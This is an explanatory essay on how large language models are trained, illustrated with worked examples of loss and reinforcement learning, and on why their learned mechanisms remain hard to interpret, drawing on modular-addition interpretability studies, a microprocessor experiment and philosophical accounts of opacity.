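# What large language models learn, why their makers cannot yet read it, and what that means for forecasting their limits

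## What do developers specify when they train a large language model?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. To write a reply, the program picks one of the likely continuations, adds it to the text and runs again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers specify the structure of the network, the text it learns from and the score that training should improve. They do not write the procedure the trained model uses to answer a question, and for the most part they cannot say what that procedure is. This matters for predicting how far such models can go, because forecasts of a machine's limits usually start from knowledge of how it works.

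### The parts of a model

Text enters a model as tokens, which are short strings of characters such as whole words, punctuation marks or fragments that need not mean anything on their own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokeniser splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291.

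The model replaces each token number with a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer first applies attention, which lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the vector for "bat" may at first carry features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier. The layer then passes the vectors through neurons, small units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and apply a simple fixed function to the result. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. This design is called the transformer, and nearly all current language models use some version of it.

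The weights in those sums are the model's parameters. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they stay fixed. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it turns an input into an output, so they change with every prompt.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a small model with a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, vectors of 2,048 numbers, and 16 layers with 8,192 neurons each. It has 1.48 billion parameters, of which about 0.41 billion only translate between tokens and vectors. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them to process each token.

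### One training step

The parameters begin as random numbers, so the model at first outputs gibberish. Researchers start with random values because they do not know how to choose good ones in advance, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*.

Training then shows the model real text and compares its probabilities with what the text actually contains. Suppose the text reads "She put the kettle on the stove", and the model, given everything up to "the", assigns "stove" a probability of 0.10. The loss, the score that training pushes down, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

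loss = −ln(0.10) ≈ 2.30

If the model had given "stove" a probability of 0.50, the loss would have been −ln(0.50) ≈ 0.69, and a probability of 1 would have made it zero. The formula uses only the probability of the token that actually came next, so a model that had put most of its probability on "hob" would get no credit for a sensible guess. The formula also has no term for grammar, truth or usefulness.

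A single passage yields one such prediction at every position, and the training program averages the loss over millions of positions at a time. It then computes, for each parameter, the slope of the loss: how much the average would rise or fall if that parameter increased very slightly and the others stayed put. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small distance downhill:

new value = old value − learning rate × slope

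With a slope of 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.0006, a parameter falls by 0.000012. Nobody looks at that parameter or decides what it is for. Developers use refinements of this rule, called optimisers, which adjust the size or direction of the steps. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) lists AdamW as the optimiser for its one-billion-parameter model, and DeepSeek-AI uses a newer one, Muon. DeepSeek-AI also adds a second objective, predicting several tokens ahead, to the usual one.

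Developers call this first and longest phase pretraining. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document it unusually fully in *Olmo 3*, because their employer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, released the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models. Their 32-billion-parameter model trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of roughly 8.4 million, so training updated all 32 billion parameters some 650,000 times.

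### Later training

A pretrained model continues text. If given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute this problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks. Their solution at OpenAI produced a set of models called InstructGPT, and much later work followed the same approach.

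The team hired 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote model answers, and the team trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). Next the contractors ranked outputs, and the team trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally the team used reinforcement learning, in which the language model produced outputs, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm made the high-scoring ones more probable. The first two steps used far less data than pretraining, about 13,000 and 33,000 prompts respectively. Yet the contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

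For some tasks a program can do the scoring. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the training tasks have outcomes that a computer can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI trained directly from a pretrained model, without human demonstrations in between. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's account of the work, the algorithm draws 16 answers to each question and gives each a reward r, chiefly for being correct. What drives the update is the reward relative to the rest of the group:

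advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones, within limits on how far one update may go. When all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the mean, so the question contributes nothing to the update.

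The developers asked the model to reason before answering but did not specify what the reasoning should contain. As training went on, the responses grew longer and began to include passages where the model checked its work or tried a different approach. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the technique an improvement on learning from human feedback because it doesn't need a human. That is true only for tasks where an automatic checker exists. The finished DeepSeek-R1 also had to write well and behave acceptably, so DeepSeek-AI went back to reward models trained on preferences.

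These training stages have no standard order. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares several open models and finds that OLMo 2 had imitation first, then training on preferred and rejected answers, then reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before the preference stage. For DeepSeek-V4, the company trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then trained one model to reproduce the specialists' outputs. Ettinger and colleagues admit that the theory of this phase is less developed than that of pretraining, so they ran each stage several times with different settings and kept what worked.

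### What people choose and what training fills in

For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the main decisions were these:

| Decision | What the developers chose |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer with 64 layers, vectors of 5,120 numbers, 40 attention heads (parallel attention units) per layer |
| Size | About 32 billion parameters |
| Data | Web pages, academic PDFs, computer code and other text |
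| Objective | Next-token loss, as above |
| Update settings | Learning rate rising to 0.0006 over the first 2,000 steps, then slowly falling |
| Later training | Imitation, then preference pairs, then reinforcement learning |

Training supplied the rest, namely the value of every one of the 32 billion parameters.

Developers choose even the training data indirectly. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents, too many for any team to read, so they wrote rules for which to discard. Filters for length, repetition, language and similar properties left 38.7 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Within each topic, they then dropped the 40% that an automatic classifier rated lowest and let the best material appear up to seven times.

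These choices affect what the model learns to do. When the same team trained one-billion-parameter test models on a mixture weighted towards mathematics, the loss on correct answers to mathematics problems fell to 0.586 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.719 for the natural mixture. Developers can therefore often improve an ability they choose to target. They select the training data and the score, while gradient descent determines how the network produces better answers.

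Programmers write the rules that a conventional program follows. An online shop adds 20% tax to a price because a programmer wrote a line of code that multiplies the price by 1.2. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers of language models instead set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the model's mechanisms emerge from these.

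A language model also contains ordinary written code, but that code only specifies the order of the multiplications and additions. It is the same on the last day of training as on the first, when the output is gibberish. Training changes only the parameter values, which no one writes by hand.

People in the field often say that models are "grown, not made". The cognitive scientist Sean Trott writes in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that he has used the phrase but has mixed feelings about it. It conveys that engineers set conditions and do not directly control what develops, but it doesn't specify what is unknown. The company that trains a model knows the training task, the update rule and the final parameters, but no one has an account of how those parameters produce what the model does.

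### Behaviour, capability and mechanism

A model's behaviour, capabilities and mechanisms are distinct. If a model receives "37 × 24 =" and outputs 888, that output is behaviour, which anyone can observe without looking inside the model. A capability is more general, such as being able to multiply two-digit numbers when prompted, equipped with tools or trained further in a specified way. The mechanism is the procedure the network carries out between input and output. The network might retrieve memorised products, work digit by digit, or combine a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit, and the output would be 888 in every case.

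A model can also have abilities that its usual behaviour doesn't show. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT would summarise computer code or answer questions about it on request, while the original GPT-3 could do the same but needed more careful prompting. A user who tried only one plain request might have concluded that GPT-3 lacked the ability.

Keller and Eisenmann place mechanism in the neuroscientist David Marr's scheme for studying the brain, which describes a system at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. For a language model, the training objective is on record and the hardware is well understood, and the procedure is the level between them.

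### Three senses of "ceiling"

The word "ceiling" causes similar confusion because people apply it to a single model, to what that model could still become, and to a whole way of building models. DeepSeek-AI's work includes an example of each.

One kind of claim is about a trained model with fixed parameters, used in a fixed way. Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's pretrained model solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, with one attempt at each. An example of this kind of claim is that this model, prompted in the same way, could never score 50%.

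A ceiling may instead mean the most the same model can do with better use or further training. Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's pretrained model from 15.6% to 77.9%. Drawing several answers to each problem and keeping the most common one raised it to 86.7%, without further changes to the parameters. Researchers call such efforts to get the best out of a model "elicitation". A forecaster who had taken 15.6% as the model's limit would have been wrong by a factor of five, and the experiment does not show that 86.7% is the limit either.

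The broadest claims are about a training method, regardless of model size or length of training. *DeepSeek-R1* claims that models that learn to reason by copying human-written examples are "inherently capped" by those examples. DeepSeek-AI gives this as a reason for trying reinforcement learning, and reports that the resulting model did better on checkable tasks than comparable models trained on human demonstrations. That is evidence for reinforcement learning, but it does not establish that copying has a fixed limit, because a claim about a method also covers models that nobody has trained yet. For the same reason, a model's low score does not establish that next-token prediction has a fixed limit.

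## Why does training a model not reveal what it has learned to compute?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The loss depends only on a network's outputs for the training data. Two networks can produce the same outputs by different procedures and so get the same loss. Gradient descent reaches one of these networks through small steps chosen only to lower the loss. Knowing how a network was trained therefore does not identify the procedure it carries out.

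Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, use the four colour theorem to contrast a program people designed with a network that learns from examples. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check 1,834 cases for their proof, which is too long for a person to check by hand. They had designed the checking procedure themselves, so they could in principle have explained what the program was doing at any moment. Duede and Davey then imagine a neural network that learns from examples which graphs (sets of points joined by lines) can be coloured with four colours. People would understand the training code, since students write such code in introductory courses. But even if the network had never made a mistake, nobody would know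 what algorithm it used to judge a graph.

### What the loss leaves open

Some of the differences that the loss allows between models are trivial. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the order of the parameters but not the calculation.

Other differences matter more, and researchers often study them with modular addition, in which the count returns to zero at a fixed number, as on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 9 is 4. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on sums of this kind with 113 in place of 12. The training data was 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers, or about 3,830 pairs.

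A network could get all 3,830 training pairs right by memorising the answers or by learning to add. The training loss would be close to zero either way, although the memorising network would fail on the other 8,940 or so pairs. Any rule that matches the training answers would score just as well, whatever answers it gives elsewhere, and the number of such rules has more than 18,000 digits. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) hypothesises that only two families of circuits (sets of connected components that together do an identifiable part of a computation) matter for the loss on this task, one that memorises and one that generalises. If that is right, the reason lies in how training works, because the training loss doesn't exclude the other rules.

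The networks in the experiment soon reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs but did badly on pairs they had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, their accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late and sudden generalisation "grokking".

### A network that adds angles

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how one of these networks computed its sums. The network had one layer, with vectors of 128 numbers, four attention heads and 512 neurons. Those dimensions give roughly 227,000 parameters, so the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model is about 140,000 times larger.

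They found that the network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour takes up 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 9 is at 270°. The two angles add up to 480°, which is one full turn plus 120°, or 4 o'clock. The method needs no separate step for sums that go past 12.

The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. It combines the two points using identities from school trigonometry:

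cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The cosine and sine for 7 are −0.87 and −0.5, and for 9 they are 0 and −1. The identities turn these into −0.5 and 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 120°.

The network then computes a score for every possible answer c:

score(c) = cos(angle of a + angle of b − angle of c)

For c = 4, the result is one full turn, which has a cosine of 1, the highest possible value. The neighbouring answer 5 scores 0.87, and 10, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

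With 113 numbers on the circle, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which are too close to separate reliably. The trained network uses five circles, and adding 1 moves the point a different distance around each. On one circle, it moves the point 14/113 of a turn. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 there, because 8 steps move the point 112/113 of a turn, almost back to where it started. On another circle, where adding 1 moves the point 35/113 of a turn, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. Only the correct answer scores 1 on all five circles, so it has the highest total.

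### How the researchers checked the result

The team found the circles using the Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The connections from the neurons to the output scores consisted almost entirely of waves at five frequencies, one for each circle, with less than 0.55% of the whole left over. The score formula above accounted for 95% of the variation in the outputs. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a trigonometric formula at a single frequency.

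A formula can fit a network's outputs without describing how the network produces them, so the team also altered the network and measured what happened. Replacing the activations of the 433 neurons with the values from the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not change accuracy. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything except the five cut it by 70%. Removing the cosine and sine directions for all five frequencies from the neurons' activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the ln(113) ≈ 4.73 expected from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

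This is unusually strong evidence, but producing it took a great deal of manual work on a tiny network with one task. In *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay on US mathematics funding, Park (2026) adds that the researchers could decode the network only because they recognised Fourier structure.

Research on multiplication gives some support to that view. Researchers who applied the same wave analysis to networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime found a jumble of all frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the jumble to the choice of analysis. The non-zero numbers modulo a prime are all powers of a single number, so multiplying two of them amounts to adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. An analysis suited to multiplication showed a few clear frequencies,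 and the network turned out to add exponents much as the other networks add numbers.

### A second method for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. They called the method above the Clock and reported a second one, the Pizza, in other networks. The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, then averages the points for the two numbers being added, which gives a point inside the circle, halfway between them.

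On a 12-hour clock, 7 and 9 add up to 4, and the point halfway between them lies in the direction of 240°. The numbers 1 and 3 also add up to 4, and their halfway point lies in the opposite direction, at 60°. The halfway points of all pairs that add up to 4 fall on this one line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The network can therefore find the answer from the line, or more precisely from the pair of opposite "pizza slices" around it. This works because doubling either angle gives 4 o'clock, since 2 × 240° is 480° and 2 × 60° is 120°, which are the same direction.

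The Clock method has to multiply values from one input by values from the other, which attention makes possible. The Pizza method needs only averages and absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute easily.

Networks of both kinds gave the right answer every time, so the answers alone could not tell them apart. The scores behind the answers could. The Pizza's score contains an extra factor:

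Pizza score(c) = |cos(half the angle between a and b)| × Clock score(c)

On a single 12-hour circle, the right answer would get these scores:

| Sum (answer 4) | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 + 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 + 9 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 6 + 10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 + 11 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the two numbers are on opposite sides of the clock and their halfway point is the centre. The same is true of 1 and 7, whose sum is 8, so the Pizza method cannot tell these pairs apart with one circle. More circles largely solve the problem. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. A Clock network with three circles still got everything right.

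The team used the pattern in the table to measure how little the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the measure was 0.17 for their example Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network. They also ran a test that required access to the inside of the network, calculating how the score would respond to a slight change in the vector for the first number, and then for the second. Averaging treats both inputs alike, so the two responses should match in a Pizza network. The responses were 99% similar in the Pizza network and 33% similar in the Clock network.

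The training data were the same in every case. Which of the two methods a network learned depended on its width and how much it relied on attention, with a sharp boundary between the methods. Many networks used neither method. Among one-layer networks with perfect accuracy, only about a third arranged the numbers in clean circles. For networks with two to four layers, the proportion was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these networks for later.

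### Are the Clock and the Pizza really different?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute the distinction in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention all follow one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each circle in the networks narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the correct answer is the one in every set.

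In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined whole groups of neurons together in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, the signals entering a group of neurons formed the same flat disc, which is the pattern that averaging produces. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. They found a torus (the shape of a ring doughnut) instead in networks that received the two numbers side by side rather than added together.

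If they are right, the Clock and the Pizza are not an example of two algorithms learned from the same data. The argument about the loss does not depend on this example, because memorising and adding both fit the training pairs, and networks with disc and torus patterns learn the same sums in different ways. The disagreement also suggests that open access is not enough to establish what a network computes. The data and the loss were known, and Zhong and colleagues had put trained networks online, but more than two years later specialists still disagreed about whether two very small networks used the same algorithm.

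"The same algorithm" can mean a shared general plan or a shared sequence of steps, which is part of the difficulty. But *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) found competing explanations even when the type of explanation was held fixed. The team trained tiny networks on logical functions such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Their main example had two layers of three neurons, small enough for a computer to check the candidate explanations one by one. Several different parts of the network each reproduced its behaviour without error. The team also tested two candidate algorithms by changing values inside the network, and the output changed exactly as each algorithm predicted.

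*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a related result, that circuits with different structures performed the same function in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not always need to be unique. For some purposes, an explanation may be enough if it predicts what the network will do or lets people change it.

### Why watching the training run does not help

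Researchers can record a training run in full, since every parameter value is in the computer's memory at every step. For the Olmo 3 model, the record would contain about 21 quadrillion small changes, one for each parameter at each update. Each entry would give the size and direction of a change, but not what the parameter does for the network.

Stein and Raidl (2026) use "learning opacity" to mean the lack of understanding of how a network's weights develop during training. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, they argue that this opacity persists even when researchers have the algorithm, settings, data and code, because training behaves like the complex systems that natural scientists study.

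One feature of such systems is that small differences at the start can grow. Stein and Raidl give the example of a simple formula for population growth, in which each generation's size depends on the last:

next value = 4 × value × (1 − value)

Starting from 0.51, the tenth value is about 0.53, but starting from 0.52, it is about 0.996. Neural networks can be similarly sensitive to the rule for choosing their random starting weights. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues found that a network failed to learn under one rule but learned under another that differed in a single setting.

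It is also hard to trace a chain of causes from one weight to the finished network, because the weights affect one another during training. The slope that determines how one weight changes depends on the current values of the other weights, and once that weight has changed, it affects their slopes in the next step. The order of the training examples can also affect how fast a network learns and how well it does on new data.

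Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this opacity is irreducible. Their evidence supports the more modest claim that practitioners often cannot predict the effect of a choice without running the training. Much of that evidence comes from image classifiers, some of them more than ten years old. Training can also follow a regular overall pattern even when its details are unpredictable. Nanda and colleagues saw grokking in all five runs of their main experiment, each from a different random start, and McCracken and colleagues found the same general structure across many networks. Stein and Raidl suggest that describing training at a coarser level might make it easier to understand.

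After decoding the finished modular-addition network, Nanda and colleagues measured how much each earlier version from its training relied on the five frequencies. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers and did not use the frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied on them more and more, while the loss on both the training pairs and the unseen pairs stayed flat. The loss on unseen pairs fell suddenly only after that, as the memorised answers faded.

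The loss curve, the usual record of training, therefore showed almost no sign of the change while the network was switching from one method to another. The measurements that did show it required the five frequencies, which the team knew from analyzing the finished network. Whether internal measurements can give advance warning of a new ability is a separate question.

### Is it enough to know the data and the objective?

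Developers often don't need to know the procedure a model has learned, because they can tell what the model is for and roughly what it will do well from what it learned from and the score it was trained to improve. The Olmo 3 team, for example, did not need to know how their test models did mathematics to make them better at it.

In the modular-addition experiments, however, the data and the prediction loss did not determine the answers on new inputs. Nanda and colleagues also used weight decay, which steadily pulls parameters towards zero and so favours solutions with small weights. Without it or some similar pressure, their networks learned the training pairs but never grokked. A defender of the objection could count weight decay as part of the training objective. Even then, someone would have to run the training to find out whether and when the network would switch from memorising to adding.

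Inspecting the training data has limits too. Stein and Raidl describe an experiment in which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang altered one training image so slightly that a person could not see the difference. Training on the altered image changed the network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. Someone who had looked at every training image would have no reason to expect this.

The procedure also affects which inputs a network comes close to getting wrong, even if all its answers are correct. A network that averages points, as in the Pizza method, has little margin for error when two numbers lie nearly opposite each other on a circle. One could not predict from the definition of modular addition that those sums would be harder than others.

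With modular addition, researchers can make up for some of this ignorance by testing all 12,769 pairs. A language model has far too many possible inputs to test, and most have no single correct continuation to check against. If a model solves a mathematics problem, researchers cannot tell from the training objective whether it recalled a similar solution or used a method that would also work on unfamiliar problems. The two possibilities lead to different forecasts of what the model could do on harder problems.

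## In what sense is a language model a black box, and what follows from that?

Researchers often call a model a black box when they cannot tell whether it recalled a solution or worked one out. They mean that they can observe its behaviour but do not know the mechanism behind it. Russell (2023), a computer scientist, told a US Senate subcommittee that large language models are opaque because "their internal principles of operation are unknown". Bau Lab's *AI Action Plan RFI*, a 2025 submission to the US government by academic researchers, says that "AI systems are black boxes".

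"Black box" can describe two different situations. In the first, a company keeps a model's parameters to itself, so outsiders can only send in text and read what comes back. In the second, anyone can download the parameters, but nobody can work out what most of them do.

### Closed models and unreadable models

COMPAS is a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who classes COMPAS as a black box because it is proprietary. Its documentation suggests that it is not too complex to understand. The paper also cites Jenna Burrell, who adds lack of technical training as a source of opacity, since any program is a black box to someone who cannot read code.

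Olmo 3 is the reverse of COMPAS. It is fully open, but nobody can tell from its parameters how it does most of what it does. The models behind ChatGPT are black boxes to outsiders in both ways. Trott points out that OpenAI's employees presumably know the training details and parameter values, so they lack only an understanding of how the models work.

Closed access can mislead outsiders about where a behaviour comes from. Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, gives the example of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. In the system prompt, the hidden instructions placed before the user's text, the company told Grok to provide "truthful and based insights". Someone who saw only the replies could not have known whether their tone came from the parameters or from that instruction. Salvaggio argues that companies choose this kind of secrecy and could end it without understanding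 neural networks any better.

Access also affects what outsiders can learn about a model's abilities. *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024), an open letter to a US government agency, quotes Stephen Casper and colleagues on the value of "white-box" access, which includes the parameters, activations and slopes of the loss. This access lets an auditor attack a model more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and train it further. An auditor with only a chat window may therefore underestimate what the model could do.

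Thomas Fel, who studied vision models at Harvard's Kempner Institute, prefers to call a system we can't yet read a "glass box". In Harvard Gazette's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, he says of the numbers inside: "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet." The description also fits open language models. Duede (2022) likewise argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that a neural network is fully transparent as mathematics, but its logic is largely "semantically unintelligible".

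### What neuroscientists' methods found in a microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether full access to a system is enough to understand it. Many neuroscientists hoped that they could explain the brain with enough data from enough neurons. This is hard to test on a brain because nobody knows the right explanation, so Jonas and Kording chose a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64.

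Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, and built a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording could therefore read the state of every transistor and wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, and alter any part. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's "behaviours" and applied the standard methods of neuroscience.

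Neuroscientists often study a part of the brain by looking at what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the processor could still draw the first frame of each game. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 186 each stopped only one game when disabled. These 186 carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game, but a researcher who knew nothing about processors might have concluded that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors".

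The other methods gave results that were partly right or hard to use:

- A comparison of each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen turned up a few that followed the brightness closely. The five that Jonas and Kording present as examples had no direct role in setting it.
- A statistical test of whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another correctly found that the registers, which are small stores of numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. For Pitfall, the test missed the influence in the opposite direction.
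- A method that compresses the activity of all the transistors into six patterns picked up the processor's clock and the signal for reading from or writing to memory. Both signals are real, but knowing that they are there does not explain how the chip runs a program.

Jonas and Kording blame their methods rather than concluding that a processor is beyond understanding. They suggest that they would have done better if they could have controlled exactly what code the chip ran, or if they had known that processors contain adders and had searched for them. Nanda and colleagues had a similar advantage when they studied modular addition, because they had a specific algorithm in mind and could predict which deletions should matter.

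Jonas and Kording discuss one standard of understanding, which is whether researchers can replace a part of a system with a synthetic part that does the same job. The modular-addition work came close to meeting this standard by replacing most of the network's neurons with formulas. No comparable replacement exists for a whole language model.

The comparison with a processor has limits, since engineers designed the chip in separate modules and nobody designed the inside of a trained network, so methods that fail on one might work on the other. But Jonas and Kording could recognise a misleading result because they already knew how the chip worked, while researchers who study a language model have no such knowledge to check their results against.

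### How philosophers divide up opacity

Philosophers have tried to say more exactly what people lack when a system is opaque. A single example, such as the model that receives "37 × 24 =" and outputs 888, makes their distinctions easier to compare.

Paul Humphreys introduced the idea of epistemic opacity in work on computer simulations. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) quotes his definition of essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to a person at a given time if that person, by nature, cannot know every element of it that matters for knowledge, such as for deciding whether to believe its result. To produce one token, a model with 32 billion parameters performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 64 billion operations. A person doing one operation per second without a break would need about 2,000 years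 to complete them.

That does not settle whether the model is essentially opaque, because the definition depends on which elements are relevant. The modular-addition network also performs more operations than anyone would want to follow, but a few lines of trigonometry describe what it does. If a similarly short description existed for how a language model multiplies, people could know what mattered about the process without following all 64 billion steps. Nobody has shown whether such descriptions exist for most of what language models do.

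Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- **Algorithmic transparency** is knowledge of the high-level rules that turn input into output. In the example, it would mean knowing whether the model remembers 888 or calculates it.
- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules. For a network, that includes how the parameters do so, such as which neurons work out the last digit.
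- **Run-time transparency** is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the exact prompt, the hardware and any random choice between tokens.

Someone who runs Olmo 3 on their own computer can have nearly complete run-time transparency but very little of the other two kinds of transparency. A ChatGPT user has little of any of the three.

Duede applies Creel's scheme to neural networks and claims that we cannot know which algorithm a network implements, because the network develops the algorithm during training. The work on modular addition shows that this claim is too strong in general, but it currently holds for most of what large models do.

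Florian Boge separates opacity about *how* a network learns from opacity about *what* it learns. With multiplication, the first concerns how training on ordinary text led to correct products. The second concerns the regularities the network picked up, which might include that the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the numbers multiplied. Stein and Raidl's "learning opacity" is about the how.

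Anders Søgaard makes a similar division but ties it to particular outputs and parameters. Inference opacity is not knowing why a network gives a certain output for a certain input, such as 888 for this prompt. Training opacity is not knowing why the parameters have the values they do, given the training data. A researcher might trace the calculation of 888 through the network without discovering which documents the model learned multiplication from.

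These distinctions matter because different claims about limits require different knowledge. A researcher deriving the limits of one model with fixed parameters would need to know the procedure it uses, so inference opacity is the obstacle. Deriving the limits of a training method would require knowing what training will produce in models that nobody has built yet, and tracing every calculation in today's models would not be enough to show that.

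In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan argues that when scientists use a model to learn about something else, such as a disease, their understanding is limited by a lack of evidence connecting the model to that thing, rather than by the model's complexity. She calls this lack of evidence "link uncertainty". Suppose a language model reliably predicts which sentences English speakers will find ungrammatical. To learn from it how people judge grammar, a linguist needs evidence that people rely on the same cues as the model, which a complete diagram of the model's circuits would not provide.

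Sullivan's argument works well for the linguist, but it helps less with forecasting what a language model will be able to do, because there the model itself is under study. Evidence about people or diseases cannot make up for not knowing the model's procedure, although evidence about the model's behaviour may partly do so.

### A dispute over whether anyone understands the models

In a 2023 letter to President Biden about AI regulation, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged that supporters of AI safety rules often call models black boxes, but claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The heads of the AI startups Replit and Mistral signed the letter, according to the Press Herald. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, a page from a campaign against building superhuman AI, quotes the passage and reports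 that the firm repeated the claim in evidence to the UK Parliament, as did one of its partners, Martin Casado, at a US Senate forum.

Interpretability researchers rejected the claim. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and was lead author on the modular-addition work, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false. Leo Gao of OpenAI said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate" to say that people do not understand how neural networks work. Casado later admitted, when pressed, that the claim was untrue. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter, called it "clearly incorrect" and said he had not proofread the letter.

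The letter also said that the supposed solution ensured the integrity of open-source models. Releasing a model openly lets outsiders inspect its parameters, but it does not explain the logic behind the model's conclusions. The letter itself had described the problem as a lack of transparency about that logic.

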